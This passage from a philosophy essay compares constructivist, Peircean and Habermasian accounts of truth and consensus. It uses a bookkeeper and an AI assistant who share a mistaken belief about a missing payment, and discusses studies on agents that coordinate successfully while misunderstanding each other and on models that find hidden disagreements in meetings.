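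He was also careful not to infer too much from smooth conversation. Like Glanville, he thought listeners build their own understanding of what they hear, and added that they stop adjusting it once it causes no trouble. He wrote that to find a fit "simply means not to notice any discrepancies".

### Von Foerster and Maturana on observers

Heinz von Foerster ran the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois from the late 1950s to the mid-1970s, and its circle included Gordon Pask and the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana. In his 1973 lecture *On Constructing a Reality*, von Foerster argued from how the nervous system works. His main point, as Riegler (2001) recounts it in *Towards a Radical Constructivist Understanding of Science*, is that a nerve cell's response does not encode the physical nature of whatever caused it. When von Foerster sees a table and then touches it,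 he says only that the two sensations correlate, and that "here is a table" is his description of the result. A realist would say that the touch confirms what he saw.

Von Foerster gave other observers a stricter role than von Glasersfeld did. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Relativity* states his principle of relativity, under which two observers must reject a construction that holds for each of them separately but not for both together. Earthlings and Venusians can each consistently claim to live at the centre of the universe, but their claims conflict once they meet. Nobody can prove the principle, and an observer who rejects it remains the centre of the universe. In the invoice case, the principle would make the bookkeeper take the customer's view seriously once the two were in touch. It would not help before then, because the belief that the payment is missing holds for the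 bookkeeper and the assistant both separately and together.

Maturana came to similar conclusions from biology, and compared the mind to a pilot flying on instruments, who keeps the readings in the right sequence and never has to look outside. For him, agreement belongs to a domain, meaning a set of observers and the operations they can carry out. Maturana (1978), in *Biology of Language*, describes science as one such domain. Its statements are valid for a "standard observer" who can perform the required operations, and only where such observers exist and operate. "There is no matching line in the export" would be valid for anyone who can open the file and search it. "The payment has not arrived" requires other operations, including checking the second account. Maturana's approach is therefore useful in practice because it makes people say which operations their agreement is based on. But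 it offers no independent reality to settle a dispute between domains. According to *Distinguishing the Observer*, he thinks the only possible realities are those that observers bring forth by the distinctions they make.

### What the view offers a person and an AI

Davidson's argument left it unclear whether an assistant that has learned mostly from text means anything by "payment". A radical constructivist can leave that question open, because the bookkeeper and the assistant can work together without claiming access to reality or to each other's concepts. Each builds a model of the other and adjusts it until their joint work succeeds.

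Von Glasersfeld's work on children's arithmetic shows how knowledge might work without matching reality. He and his colleague Les Steffe compared it to working with foreigners when you share only fragments of a language. Children struggling with a sum rarely act at random, but their methods can seem outlandish to an adult. The researchers had to imagine how what a child did could have led to the child's answer. They could build this explanation only from their own concepts, and they could never compare it directly with the child's thinking. They could hope only that it fitted what they had seen and would keep fitting what they saw next.

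A bookkeeper can treat a strange answer from the assistant in the same way. If the assistant calls an invoice overdue three days early, the bookkeeper can guess that the assistant counts from the printed date, and test that guess on another invoice. As in Pask's teachback, the bookkeeper is looking for the procedure behind the answer.

Viability is difficult to apply to an AI assistant because it depends on goals. Von Glasersfeld starts from organisms that like some experiences and avoid others, and it is unclear whether an assistant has goals in that sense. In practice the person using the assistant usually decides what counts as success, so saying that the work succeeds may mean little more than that this person is satisfied.

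### The charge of solipsism

If we know only worlds that we have constructed ourselves, it is hard to see how we could know other people. Mazzoni and Castañon, in *Construtivismo Radical ou Trivial?* (2014), develop this problem into a dilemma for von Glasersfeld, who says that we construct our ideas without access to reality, but also that our surroundings and other people limit what we can construct. They argue that his view is *solipsism*, in which each of us can know only our own mind, unless he keeps these limits, in which case it is Piaget's ordinary realism renamed. They conclude that he holds both positions and contradicts himself.

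Cato (2006), in *Of the Trivial and the Radical*, applies the charge to the second level of viability. If my friend is my own construction, my friend will naturally do what I predict, so their doing so corroborates nothing.

Constructivists deny that their view amounts to solipsism. Von Glasersfeld says that experience refutes solipsism daily, because the world is hardly ever what we would like it to be. Riegler distinguishes the claim that only one mind exists from the claim that a mind has only its own experiences to work with. Radical constructivists make the second claim and take no position on whether an outside world exists. *Against Constructivism* (2010), a paper by the philosopher Margaret Boden, draws much the same line between radical constructivists and "ontic" constructivists, who deny that there is a mind-independent world.

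Cato's objection seems too strong. Friends do take the wrong road, and "construction", whatever it means, does not let anyone decide what a friend will do.

It is harder to explain where the limits come from. Riegler locates them among the constructions themselves. Old ideas limit which new ones we can build, much as a road network limits where a car can go. We cannot decide to walk through a closed door, because our idea of a door and the experience of bumping into one depend on each other. This may explain why long-held ideas are hard to change, but it does not explain why the customer's proof of payment can surprise the bookkeeper, whose beliefs about the invoice are all consistent with one another.

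Von Glasersfeld's own position is stronger here, since he allows that an unknown reality may be what obstructs us. He can say without contradiction that something limits our ideas and that we cannot describe it. But Gregory Kelly, whom Cato quotes, points out that a key that has to fit suggests a lock that exists independently of the key. One could add that a burglar who has tried ten keys and knows their shapes has learned something about the lock, if only which shapes do not fit. Von Glasersfeld would say that this is still a description in terms of keys. That seems right, but it is a weak reason for saying that the burglar knows nothing about the lock.

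### Whether "this works" is a claim of fact

The statement that nobody can know reality looks like knowledge about reality, or at least about people. Von Glasersfeld saw this problem and wrote that he would contradict himself if he claimed that constructivism truly describes an objective state of affairs. He offers it as a way of thinking that may prove useful, applying the standard of viability to his own theory.

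Mazzoni and Castañon answer that the idea of a real world has been extremely useful to science, so by that standard nobody has a reason to give it up. They also ask how a constructivist could accept as viable a theory that implies constructivism is false. The second point is easy to answer, since calling a theory viable does not mean calling it true, and two very different theories may both be viable. The first is harder, because von Glasersfeld can recommend his view to people it helps, such as teachers who want to know why a pupil's mistake made sense to the pupil, but he cannot tell a satisfied realist that realism is mistaken.

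A related problem is that constructivists often cite evidence about brains or evolution. Riegler, for example, uses findings about nerve cells to support his claim that the mind is closed. But if we cannot know a mind-independent world, we cannot know that it contains nerve cells that behave this way. Von Glasersfeld criticised others for treating the theory of evolution as a description of reality, and later stressed that his own theory did not come from empirical studies.

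The concept of viability raises the same question in a more practical form. Suppose the bookkeeper says, "Searching the export works." This could mean at least three things:

- *It has caused no trouble that I have noticed.* This is true on 10 April, and it is compatible with being wrong about the payment.
- *It has caused no trouble.* The bookkeeper may be wrong about this, for example because a colleague dealt with last year's complaints.
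- *It will go on working.* This is a prediction, and the next letter from a customer may refute it.

In each case the statement is correct only if things went, or will go, as the bookkeeper says. A constructivist could reply that the statement, too, is merely viable. But then we can ask whether it really is viable to believe that searching the export works, and the same question arises each time the constructivist repeats the reply.

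The better reply is to accept that claims about success are claims of fact, but about experience rather than a reality behind it. Von Glasersfeld can say this consistently, because he denies only that we can know what lies beyond experience. His objection to the correspondence standard then matters much less for the invoice. Anyone at the firm can open the second account's statement and see the line for 20 March, so the money there is within experience. A constructivist and a realist would both tell the bookkeeper to look there, and both would withdraw the late fee.

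### Successful misunderstandings

Von Glasersfeld warned that fit is no sign of a match, which implies that two parties could work together perfectly while meaning different things. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which this happens about half the time.

The simulation is a *signalling game*, in which simple artificial agents invent a vocabulary. In each episode, one agent is the sender and another the receiver, and they are in separate environments. The sender sees a state, such as a red or a green light, and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and opens or closes a switch. Both then get a reward of 1 if the action suits the state and −1 if it does not. The sender never sees the action, and neither agent knows which action suits which light. The researchers chose this extreme arrangement to represent populations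 whose members perceive the world very differently, such as humans and AI systems.

Each agent learns by adding up rewards. When it sends, it records the total reward each signal has earned for each light, and when it receives, it records the total reward each action has earned for each signal. It prefers the choice that has earned the most reward, but sometimes explores at random, at a rate that falls to zero over the first 5,000 episodes.

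To see how a misunderstanding can succeed, suppose that red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it:

- When agent A sends, "ba" stands for red and "du" for green. Agent B has learned to open the switch on "ba" and close it on "du".
- When B sends, "du" stands for red and "ba" for green. A has learned to open the switch on "du" and close it on "ba".

The two agents earn the reward in every exchange, even though they use each signal for opposite colours. If A heard its own signal for red, it would wrongly close the switch. Kondylidis and colleagues count an exchange as a successful misunderstanding when the pair earns the reward but the sender would have acted differently in the receiver's place.

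The agents can also learn something false about their environment from the misunderstanding. If A assumes that B reacts to "ba" as A would, it will infer from the reward that closing the switch is the correct response to red, and each further success will seem to confirm this.

The experiments had two phases of 10,000 episodes each. In the first, a population settled on its signals. In the second, agents met partners they had not played with before. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times, with these average results:

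| First phase | Reward at its end | Sender's intent met | Second phase | Reward at its end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all pairs play | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
| Three agents, one pair never plays | 0.99 | 50% | That pair may play too | 0.71 |

The pairs of agents coordinated perfectly, but in about 40% of runs the receiver never did what the sender would have done. When a third agent arrived, the populations that shared their interpretations recovered, but those that had been misunderstanding each other did not, even after another 10,000 episodes. They failed because, as in the example, the newcomer hears "ba" from A when the light is red and from B when it is green, and no single response can suit both.

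The problem was prevented when there were at least three agents and every agent could play with every other. An agent can respond correctly to two senders only if they use the signals in the same way. When this holds for all three agents, they end up with a single code. Having more than two agents was not enough by itself, since when the researchers split four agents into two groups and had each agent play only with members of the other group, about half of the runs again settled on misunderstandings. The two conditions also worked in games with three states and three actions, and in games with unequal rewards.

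Successful joint work therefore does not prove shared understanding, and one example would have been enough to show this. We cannot infer from the simulation how often people and AI systems misunderstand each other in this way. Its agents cannot ask what a signal means, and they learn to send signals separately from learning to receive them. A person and an assistant start with a common language and can rephrase what they mean.

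The remedy is still useful when people only appear to agree. If the assistant counts the 30 days from the printed date and the bookkeeper counts from receipt, a credit controller who works with both is likely to encounter the difference. But the remedy would not reveal the missing payment if the credit controller relied on the same export.

### Hidden disagreement in real meetings

People with a common language also leave conversations with different ideas of what they agreed. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, a modern programming library. The lead meant an older system with a similar name, but neither of them could have detected the misunderstanding from what they said.

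People can't report a disagreement they don't know they have, so Liu and colleagues had a language model read the transcript and write multiple-choice questions about what the participants had settled. The participants answered separately, and different answers to the same question pointed to a possible hidden disagreement.

They tried this on 18 working meetings with 43 participants. Three models wrote questions for each meeting. Without knowing which model had written which question, the participants judged whether each difference was a real disagreement that nobody had voiced. A small model the researchers had trained for the task found 2.89 such disagreements per meeting, while GPT-5.4, a much larger general model, found 1.89. Together the three models found 87 distinct disagreements, nearly five per meeting, and there may have been others they all missed.

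Some of these disagreements may not have existed before the questions were asked. Someone who has never thought about a point will still pick an option, and may then see a disagreement where they previously had no view. But having no view can cause the same trouble later as a disagreement.

The researchers also tested nine models on 300 artificial dialogues in which they had planted disagreements. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its questions that addressed a planted disagreement with the share of planted disagreements it found. GPT-5.4 did best, with 49.5%, up from 32.2% when it only had to list the disagreements. When it could also read the participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts, it scored 84.4%. The main obstacle was therefore missing information, which a cleverer reader of the same transcript would also lack. Only about a quarter of the planted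 disagreements were about the meaning of a term, and the rest concerned matters such as scope, procedure, or what each side took for granted.

All the meetings were between people, so they don't show the rate for conversations with an AI. The method does seem to help AI systems that work together. On HiddenBench, a test of group problem-solving, teams of agents solved 24.6% of problems after ordinary discussion and 35.4% when the trained model's questions prompted them to talk further. Telling them to reconsider whether they still disagreed raised the score only to 26.2%. The bookkeeper could apply the idea by writing down an answer to "From which day do we count?" before seeing the assistant's.

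### When the world corrects a shared error

Comparing separate answers cannot reveal a mistake that both parties make, so the correction has to come from what happens when they act. If people encounter reality only when their ideas break down, as von Glasersfeld thought, the two parties will learn from a failure only if they find out about it while they can still connect it with the belief that caused it.

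Some errors meet this condition almost at once. If a person and an assistant agree on code that calls a nonexistent function, the program stops when it reaches the call. The late fee error takes longer, but a customer who has paid will probably write back within days.

Other errors cause no visible failure. If the customer carelessly pays twice, the bookkeeper and the assistant will take the money as a sign that they were right. If they wrongly agree that an expense is tax-deductible, the tax return will go through unless the authorities examine it, perhaps years later. In the meantime the belief is viable, and they may apply it to every return they prepare.

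Even a visible failure may not expose a misunderstanding, because people explain the failure with the concepts they already have. A bookkeeper who trusts the export may read the customer's complaint and decide that the payment was lost at the bank.

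## Peirce on the agreement that inquiry would reach

A bookkeeper who explains away a customer's complaint keeps a settled belief by discounting the best evidence against it. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American logician and scientist who founded pragmatism, argued that people settle their beliefs in four ways, only one of which gives them a reason to expect the truth. He explained truth as the opinion on which people using that method would finally agree. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas later built on this version of the conditional consensus standard.

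### Four ways of settling a belief

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), Peirce distinguishes belief from doubt. A belief is a habit that guides what we do, and we are content to keep it. Doubt is uncomfortable, and we struggle to get rid of it. He calls this struggle inquiry and says that its only aim is to settle opinion. Once we firmly believe something, we are satisfied whether or not it is true, even if we imagine that we want a true opinion. Inquiry must also start from a real doubt, and writing down a question is not enough. By 10 April the bookkeeper and the assistant have no doubt left about the missing payment, so they stop.

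The simplest way to settle a belief is *tenacity*, which means holding on to what one already thinks and avoiding anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Tenacity fails in practice because we live among people who think differently, and it occurs to us that their opinions may be as good as ours.

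Under the method of *authority*, an institution settles belief for everyone. It teaches one doctrine, keeps people ignorant of the alternatives and punishes dissent. Peirce thought this far superior to tenacity, and it can keep a whole society in agreement for centuries. But no institution can control opinion on every subject, and a few people will always notice that those in other countries and ages have believed something else. They realise they hold their own beliefs only because they happened to be taught them.

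In the third method, which he calls *a priori*, people talk freely, look at a matter from different sides, and gradually come to believe what seems "agreeable to reason". Plato, for example, found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Somebody else might prefer Kepler's theory, which fits the spheres to the regular solids. Peirce compares the result to taste, which follows fashion. Even without coercion, people's upbringing and surroundings still determine what they find reasonable.

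Any of these methods could lead a firm's staff to agree that the payment is missing. They might all refuse to read letters from customers, or a manager might order them to treat the export as final. They might also decide together that the conclusion is reasonable because this customer often pays late. In each case they would have agreed on this whether or not the customer had paid.

The method of *science* is meant to remove this defect. It lets our beliefs depend on "some external permanency", something that our thinking doesn't change and that affects, or might affect, everyone. Its basic hypothesis is that there are real things whose characters don't depend on our opinions, and that anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about them will reach the one true conclusion. It is also the only one of the four methods that people can apply wrongly. An investigator can reason badly from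 observations, and further investigation can show this, but the state can't misapply a test of doctrine that is defined as what the state thinks.

Peirce saw that he could not use the method to prove the hypothesis it rests on. He replied that practising the method never gives us a reason to doubt it, whereas practising the other methods gives us reasons to doubt them. He added that everybody already uses the method for a great many things, and that it has been remarkably good at settling opinion. He also argued that anyone troubled by two conflicting claims already accepts that there is something for a claim to represent. This last point seems to me the strongest, since a bookkeeper and a customer who argue about whether a payment arrived both assume that it either did or didn't. These points don't prove the hypothesis, but Peirce offered them only to explain why he did not doubt it.

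### Truth as the end of inquiry

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce distinguishes three grades of clarity: recognising a thing, defining it, and saying what practical effects we expect from it. To call a diamond hard, for instance, is to expect that many other substances will not scratch it.

Peirce defines the real as that whose characteristics do not depend on what anybody thinks they are. Even a dream is real in one respect, because later opinions cannot change the fact that somebody dreamt it. To reach the highest grade of clarity about reality, Peirce asks what effects real things have, and answers that they cause beliefs. He therefore needs to explain how true beliefs differ from false ones, and he looks to science for an answer. One investigator may measure the speed of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by Fizeau's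 or Foucault's experiments. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each investigator improves their method.

Peirce concludes that "truth" means "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is whatever that opinion represents. He adds in a note that "fated" means only that something is sure to happen.

### Why this is not a plain consensus theory

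Peirce holds that no actual agreement makes anything true, unlike the plain form of the consensus standard, in which the parties' actual agreement is enough. He grants that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. But he holds that if another race of investigators arose after our extinction, they would still have to reach the true opinion in the end. Legg (2014) writes in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* that agreement among any number of inquirers does not guarantee truth.

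Legg also points out that the "end" of inquiry means its aim, not a date. Bertrand Russell missed this when he objected that the last man on earth would be too busy keeping warm and fed to have especially wise opinions. Peirce compared inquiry to calculating π. We can get ever closer to its value by calculating more decimal places, but we never reach a last one.

The agreement also has a cause outside opinion, as when people measure the speed of light rather than negotiate a figure for it. Lane (2020), in *Truth as Representation, Not Will*, argues that for Peirce a true belief both represents reality and is one that investigation would permanently settle. The facts help explain why investigation settles where it does. In 1902 Peirce wrote that something is so "no matter if there be an overwhelming vote against it", which is hard to reconcile with a plain consensus theory.

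Peirce's account helps answer the argument from Tarski's schema against identifying truth with agreement. It holds that the payment is missing if and only if everyone who investigated far enough would agree that it is. Investigating far enough includes opening the second account, so the absurd result no longer follows.

### Misak's reading

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) describes the philosopher Cheryl Misak's more modest version of Peirce's idea. On her reading, a true belief is one that would withstand doubt if we inquired "as far as we fruitfully could", so no further inquiry would overturn it. This version leaves out fate and the ideal limit. Misak offers it as an elucidation of truth, an account of what we commit ourselves to when we call a belief true, and thinks it pointless to look for a definition.

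By asserting that the payment has not arrived, the bookkeeper predicts that neither the bank nor the customer will be able to show otherwise. The assistant makes the same commitment by agreeing. Because what they agree on is false, they have both wrongly predicted the result of an inquiry they did not carry out.

Misak thinks the correspondence theory adds nothing useful to this, because if a belief would survive every test, asking whether it is *really* true gives an inquirer nothing more to do. *Pragmatic Scruples and the Correspondence Theory of Truth* (2010) defends the correspondence theory against her. The two views agree about the invoice, because the money is in the second account and anyone who looked could find it there.

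Misak's reading of Peirce does not give the pair a test of truth that they could apply on 10 April. They can find through inquiry that a belief has failed, but they can never observe that it would survive all future inquiry. Misak accepts this, and writes that we are never in a position to judge whether a belief is true.

### Facts that have left no trace

Suppose no record or witness remains to show whether a customer paid a shopkeeper in coins two centuries ago. The customer either did or didn't, but inquiry may never settle which. The same goes for whether Winston Churchill sneezed more often than Franklin Roosevelt on some date in 1941. If truth is what inquiry would settle, there seems to be no truth about either matter.

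Peirce raised this problem of "buried secrets" himself. He replied that we are not entitled to assume that any clear question is beyond the reach of inquiry, because nobody can know what people will discover in ten thousand years. He liked the example of Auguste Comte, who, as Legg recounts, said science could never discover the chemical composition of the stars, shortly before the spectroscope made that discovery possible.

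The example is a good warning against giving up early, but it does not solve the problem. Klemick points out in *Of Hopes and Hinges* that even if we cannot rule out recovering any particular lost fact, Peirce still needs a reason to believe that inquiry would recover all of them, which is much less plausible. Lane counts at least three solutions that Peirce tried at various times and finds none of them clearly adequate.

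How much this damages Peirce's account depends on what he meant the account to do. Christopher Hookway reads him as describing what we commit ourselves to when we call something true, which allows for truths that nobody will discover. Klemick thinks Peirce meant something closer to a definition. In a dictionary entry of 1901, Peirce wrote that the truth of "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" *consists in* the fact that further study would press that conclusion on us ever more strongly. He also wrote that a question on which opinion would never settle has no true answer. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, doubts that Peirce ever clearly stated the view now named after him, that a claim is true if and only if anyone who investigated it under ideal conditions would believe it.

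If Peirce's account of truth is a definition, lost facts are a serious objection to it, and the correspondence theory handles them better. They are a much weaker objection to Misak's elucidation, because someone who guesses how many times Churchill sneezed can still expect that no evidence will turn up against the guess.

### Whether inquiry would converge

Peirce also seems to assume that investigators would reach the same conclusions. Russell asked whether this was a generalisation from the history of research or mere optimism, and thought it rash either way. W. V. Quine saw no reason to expect one theory to fit all our experience better than every rival. Richard Rorty noted that a belief might convince everyone for any length of time and still be overturned, and he concluded that inquirers should aim at what they can justify to their peers. This aim would restore something close to the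 plain consensus standard, and the bookkeeper's peers might well have accepted the export.

Peirce's later answer was that convergence is a hope. Klemick quotes Peirce's remark that it may be indispensable for him to have $500 in the bank, because he has written cheques for that amount, but that this has never affected his balance. Likewise, inquirers need their question to have an answer, but that need is no evidence that it has one. They can still act on the hope, as a whist player with three cards left plays on the assumption that the cards lie in the only way that could save the trick. The hope covers only the question in hand, so Peirce need not suppose that people will one day have answered every question. In *Regulative Assumptions, Hinge Propositions and the Peircean Conception of Truth*, Howat instead compares Peirce's link between truth and inquiry to Wittgenstein's "hinge propositions",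 claims so basic to our thinking that we can neither support nor sensibly doubt them.

Hope does not justify every action. Klemick observes that someone holding one of ten tickets in a $1 million lottery may reasonably hope to win but should not yet put money down on a mansion. Opening a second bank statement is more like buying the ticket, since it takes little effort and may settle the matter, whereas sending a demand with a late fee is more like spending the prize before the draw.

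Quine also objected that "nearer to" makes sense for numbers but not for theories. Von Glasersfeld made a similar complaint about Popper. Legg answers that scientists can compare two theories by their new predictions. If one theory adds a hypothesis to the other, and this yields a new prediction that succeeds, the theory with the added hypothesis is nearer the truth. Von Glasersfeld could accept this comparison but say that it shows only greater viability. Peirce's followers have to add that a theory cannot keep gaining predictive power forever while moving away from the truth, which again looks more like a hope than a finding.

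### Which inquiry counts

People can inquire badly for years, so the account must say that true beliefs are those that *good enough* inquiry would settle on. If "good enough" means "good enough to reach the truth", the explanation is circular. If it means good by our present standards, truth depends on standards that may be mistaken. In the 1980s, Hilary Putnam identified truth with what we would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions, but he later moved away from that view, partly because of this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we would have to identify the ideal conditions either from a God's-eye view, which Putnam thought nobody has, or from within our current theory, which is circular.

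Peirce can partly describe good inquiry without mentioning truth. It settles questions by observation, regardless of what the inquirers prefer or the authorities command, and it is open to anyone. But this description does not determine how much inquiry is enough. For the invoice, one might require the pair to check every account the firm holds, but which accounts it holds is another question of fact that they could get wrong. Peirce says that testing whether we are following the method involves using the method.

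This is a weakness in a definition of truth. It matters less to someone trying to improve an inquiry they have already made, because the bookkeeper does not need to know what a perfect search would be to see that searching two accounts is better than searching one.

### What the bookkeeper and the assistant should do next

The pair began with the method of science when they consulted a bank record, but they stopped after one conversation about one file. Peirce's community of inquirers has no fixed membership and includes people who have not yet looked. Legg quotes Peirce's example of an inkstand on his table. Peirce might persuade himself and everyone who had seen the inkstand that it was an optical illusion, but a camera, a balance and new witnesses would eventually force him to recognise that it was real. The second account's statement could provide evidence as the camera does, and the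 customer is a new witness.

Peirce's account doesn't exclude an AI from the community of inquirers, since he was willing to admit an unknown race that came after us. But the assistant is only partly a second inquirer. It can catch an arithmetic error or a line the bookkeeper overlooked, but it has seen only the bank record the bookkeeper supplied, and it learned many of its assumptions about invoices and banks from human writing. Where people commonly assume, for instance, that a bank export shows all of a firm's payments, the assistant may assume the same through the accident of teaching that Peirce saw behind the beliefs of whole societies. Its agreement is then weaker evidence than that of someone who approached the question from a different background.

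Peirce thought pretended doubt was idle, so he would not tell the two of them to doubt everything. They can reach a real doubt by asking what made them believe that the payment was missing. They believed it because the export had no matching line, but the line would also have been absent if the customer had paid into an account that the export left out. Their belief therefore depends partly on which file somebody chose to download. Peirce expected people to begin to really doubt a belief once they saw that it depended on something "extraneous to the facts."

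They should then hold back the late fee, ask the bank for a list of the firm's accounts, search each one, and ask the customer whether and how the payment was made. Finding the line for 20 March would end their agreement. If they found no payment anywhere, they could reasonably send the demand, as long as they were ready to withdraw it if the customer produced a receipt.

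## Habermas on agreement reached under fair conditions

Peirce left open how much inquiry is enough. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) built on Peirce's account of truth, but looked at how inquirers treat each other while they argue. In his theory of the early 1970s, a statement is true if everyone would agree to it in a discussion that nobody could win except by having the better argument. Habermas later gave up this version of the conditional consensus standard as an account of truth, though he kept it for moral norms.

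Habermas came to the subject partly through politics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, what he learnt from the Nuremberg trials as a teenager shocked him deeply. His first major book, published in 1962, described the coffee houses and salons of the 17th and 18th centuries, where people set rank aside to discuss novels and, later, government policy. Nearly all of these people were educated men with property, but Habermas thought their ideal of discussion was worth keeping.

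### Claims and challenges

Suppose the assistant tells the bookkeeper, "The payment hasn't arrived, so you should charge the late fee." In Habermas's account, anyone who says this makes three *validity claims*: that the payment really is missing (truth), that charging the fee is justified (rightness), and that they mean what they say (sincerity). The speaker also implicitly guarantees to give good reasons if asked. The bookkeeper can accept or reject each claim. It is less clear why there should be exactly three, since a hearer might also object to how loudly the speaker talks.

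Habermas uses the term *communicative action* for cases where people act together because they accept each other's claims. He contrasts it with *strategic action*, in which one person influences another to do something, for instance through their fears or desires. A customer might pay a late fee because the firm has shown that it is due, or because the firm has threatened to stop deliveries. The firm gets its money either way, but the two have reached an agreement only in the first case.

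People accept most claims without comment. If the bookkeeper challenges one, the two can move from ordinary talk to *discourse*, in which they stop acting on the claim and argue about whether it holds. Discourse can test truth and rightness but not sincerity. If a son says he cares about his parents but always ignores them, more argument from him will not show that he means it, and we have to judge by what he does.

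### Truth as rational agreement

In his 1973 essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"), Habermas based a theory of truth on agreement reached under fair conditions. He began by rejecting the correspondence theory. Cormick (2020) explains in *Habermas, Rorty, and the Problem of Competent Interlocutors* that Habermas thought "reality" can only mean whatever true statements are about, so defining truth in terms of reality is backwards.

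John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, copied out the central passages from an anonymous English translation of Habermas, and his notes survive in the SAILDART archive (1983). In them, Habermas says that a speaker may ascribe a property to an object if, and only if, everyone who could enter into a dialogue with him would do the same. This includes everyone he could have met if his life had lasted as long as human history. For Habermas, someone who calls a statement true promises that rational agreement on it is possible.

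So far this is close to Peirce, but Peirce expected measurements and other experience to force inquirers to agree. Habermas wrote that what is the case is "not decided by experiential evidence, but by the course of argument". Evidence still matters on his view, since arguments about facts rest largely on it. A bank statement can help settle whether the customer paid, but only when somebody offers it and the others accept it as a reason.

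People also agree because they are afraid, deceived or tired of arguing, so Habermas needed a way to tell a rational agreement from an illusory one. His answer was the *ideal speech situation*. Any agreement that people reach under its conditions counts as rational. Everyone must have the same chance to:

1. start a discussion and keep it going, by speaking, replying, asking and answering;
2. put forward claims, interpretations, explanations and justifications, and challenge those of others;
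3. express their attitudes, feelings and intentions, so that the others can see whether they are sincere;
4. give orders and resist them, allow and forbid things, and call others to account.

The first two conditions concern the argument itself. The other two concern the participants' lives outside it, because someone who must take orders elsewhere may not feel free to disagree here. The participants must also be able to question the language used to state a claim. In the invoice case, they could ask whether "overdue" is a sensible category.

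Habermas knew that real discussions fall short of fair conditions. But he thought that people who argue seriously have to assume the conditions hold well enough, because otherwise they would have no reason to treat the result as more than a victory for one side. He later disliked the phrase "ideal speech situation", which suggested a state that real discussions could approach. In its place he listed four assumptions that people make when they argue: nobody who could make a relevant contribution has been left out, everyone has an equal voice, everyone is free to say what they honestly think, and nothing in the procedure coerces them.

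### Why a rational agreement can still be wrong

McCarthy objected, as others have, that everyone could be mistaken. He added that a robot would need the concept of truth to judge how reliable its sources were, even if it never spoke to anyone. Habermas could reply, like Peirce, that he meant the agreement people *would* reach, but McCarthy had also noticed that nobody can consult that agreement. McCarthy chose not to analyse the essay in detail, so his notes are more useful as a statement of the opposing view than as a refutation.

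The philosopher of science Mary Hesse was more sympathetic. Her paper *Habermas' Consensus Theory of Truth* (1981) begins with two problems. Philosophers had recently come to see that the meanings of scientific terms may change when theories change, and it was unclear whether interpretations in the cultural sciences could be true in the way that empirical claims are. Hesse expected that the correspondence theories most analytic philosophers relied on would prove seriously inadequate to both problems. But in *Science and objectivity*, Hesse (1982) pointed out that Habermas had not joined the debates about truth, meaning and realism that Davidson and Putnam were taking part in. Those debates matter to a consensus theory because, if the meaning of "mass" changes when physics does, physicists of different centuries may accept the same sentence and only appear to agree.

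Barbara Fultner, who later translated some of Habermas's work, argued in 1996 that he had really offered a theory of justification rather than truth. People can lose their justification for a statement when a new argument turns up, but the argument cannot make a true statement false. On 10 April the bookkeeper has a fairly good reason to believe that the payment is missing, and loses that reason when the customer sends a receipt, but the belief was false from the start.

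Albrecht Wellmer, another German philosopher, made a similar point with a historical case. Physicists in the 19th century had excellent reasons for agreeing on Newtonian physics. If rational agreement is enough for truth, we can deny that Newtonian physics is true only by denying that their agreement was rational, which seems unfair to them. An interviewer once raised a similar problem with Habermas by asking whether ancient Greeks in an ideal discussion would have arrived at the truth about physics.

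Habermas could say that the ideal conditions include enough time to finish the inquiry. That handles the cases of Newton and the Greeks, but nobody could then use the ideal agreement as a test, just as nobody can use Peirce's final opinion as one.

### The dispute about competence

The theory also has trouble explaining who has to agree. In lectures given in 1971, Habermas required agreement only from *competent* judges, and considered defining them as experts who can carry out the appropriate checks. He then asked who decides which checks are appropriate and who is an expert. If another discussion decides this, its participants must be competent too, and the explanation is circular. Fultner also saw a regress, because each claim that an agreement was rational needs a further agreement to support it.

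The ideal speech situation was meant to avoid the circularity, since we can describe its conditions without first deciding who is competent. Cormick argues that equal chances to speak may ensure that nobody is bullied into agreeing, but do not supply good arguments. A group with no medical knowledge could discuss a tumour under perfectly fair conditions and make no progress.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty made the same point against Habermas's later writings, where Habermas held that we must be able to defend what we hold true "at any time and against anybody". Rorty asked why anyone should have to defend a view of justice to Attila the Hun, or trigonometry to a three-year-old. He thought speakers need only be able to justify their beliefs to a competent audience. He seems not to have known that Habermas had once said nearly the same.

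Separating two claims resolves part of the dispute. The first is that a true statement survives objections from anybody, because an objection's merit does not depend on who raises it. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that we must look for objections everywhere. Wellmer held that we must not suppress arguments or ignore objections, but that this does not oblige us to argue with everyone who asks.

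A harder problem is that people choose their experts based on the beliefs they already hold. Western surgeons and traditional Chinese physicians would list different experts. Rorty accepted this and said that we have to start from the beliefs we have. When Wellmer later appealed to "sufficiently competent" people, Rorty replied that, without criteria for competence, this was just a way of insulting those who disagree. Cormick answers that Habermas could accept the lack of neutral criteria, because he already held that social scientists must use their own standards to judge other cultures' reasons, but he could not accept Rorty's further view that nobody can justify those standards.

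Cormick seems right that fair procedure cannot replace competence. But requiring competence as well does not solve the problem with the agreement about the invoice. The bookkeeper and the assistant can both read an export, count 30 days and apply a contract, so they are competent by any ordinary test, but they lack one bank statement. We could call them incompetent until they know every account the firm holds, but then we would have to settle a question of fact before we could say whose agreement counts.

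### What Habermas changed

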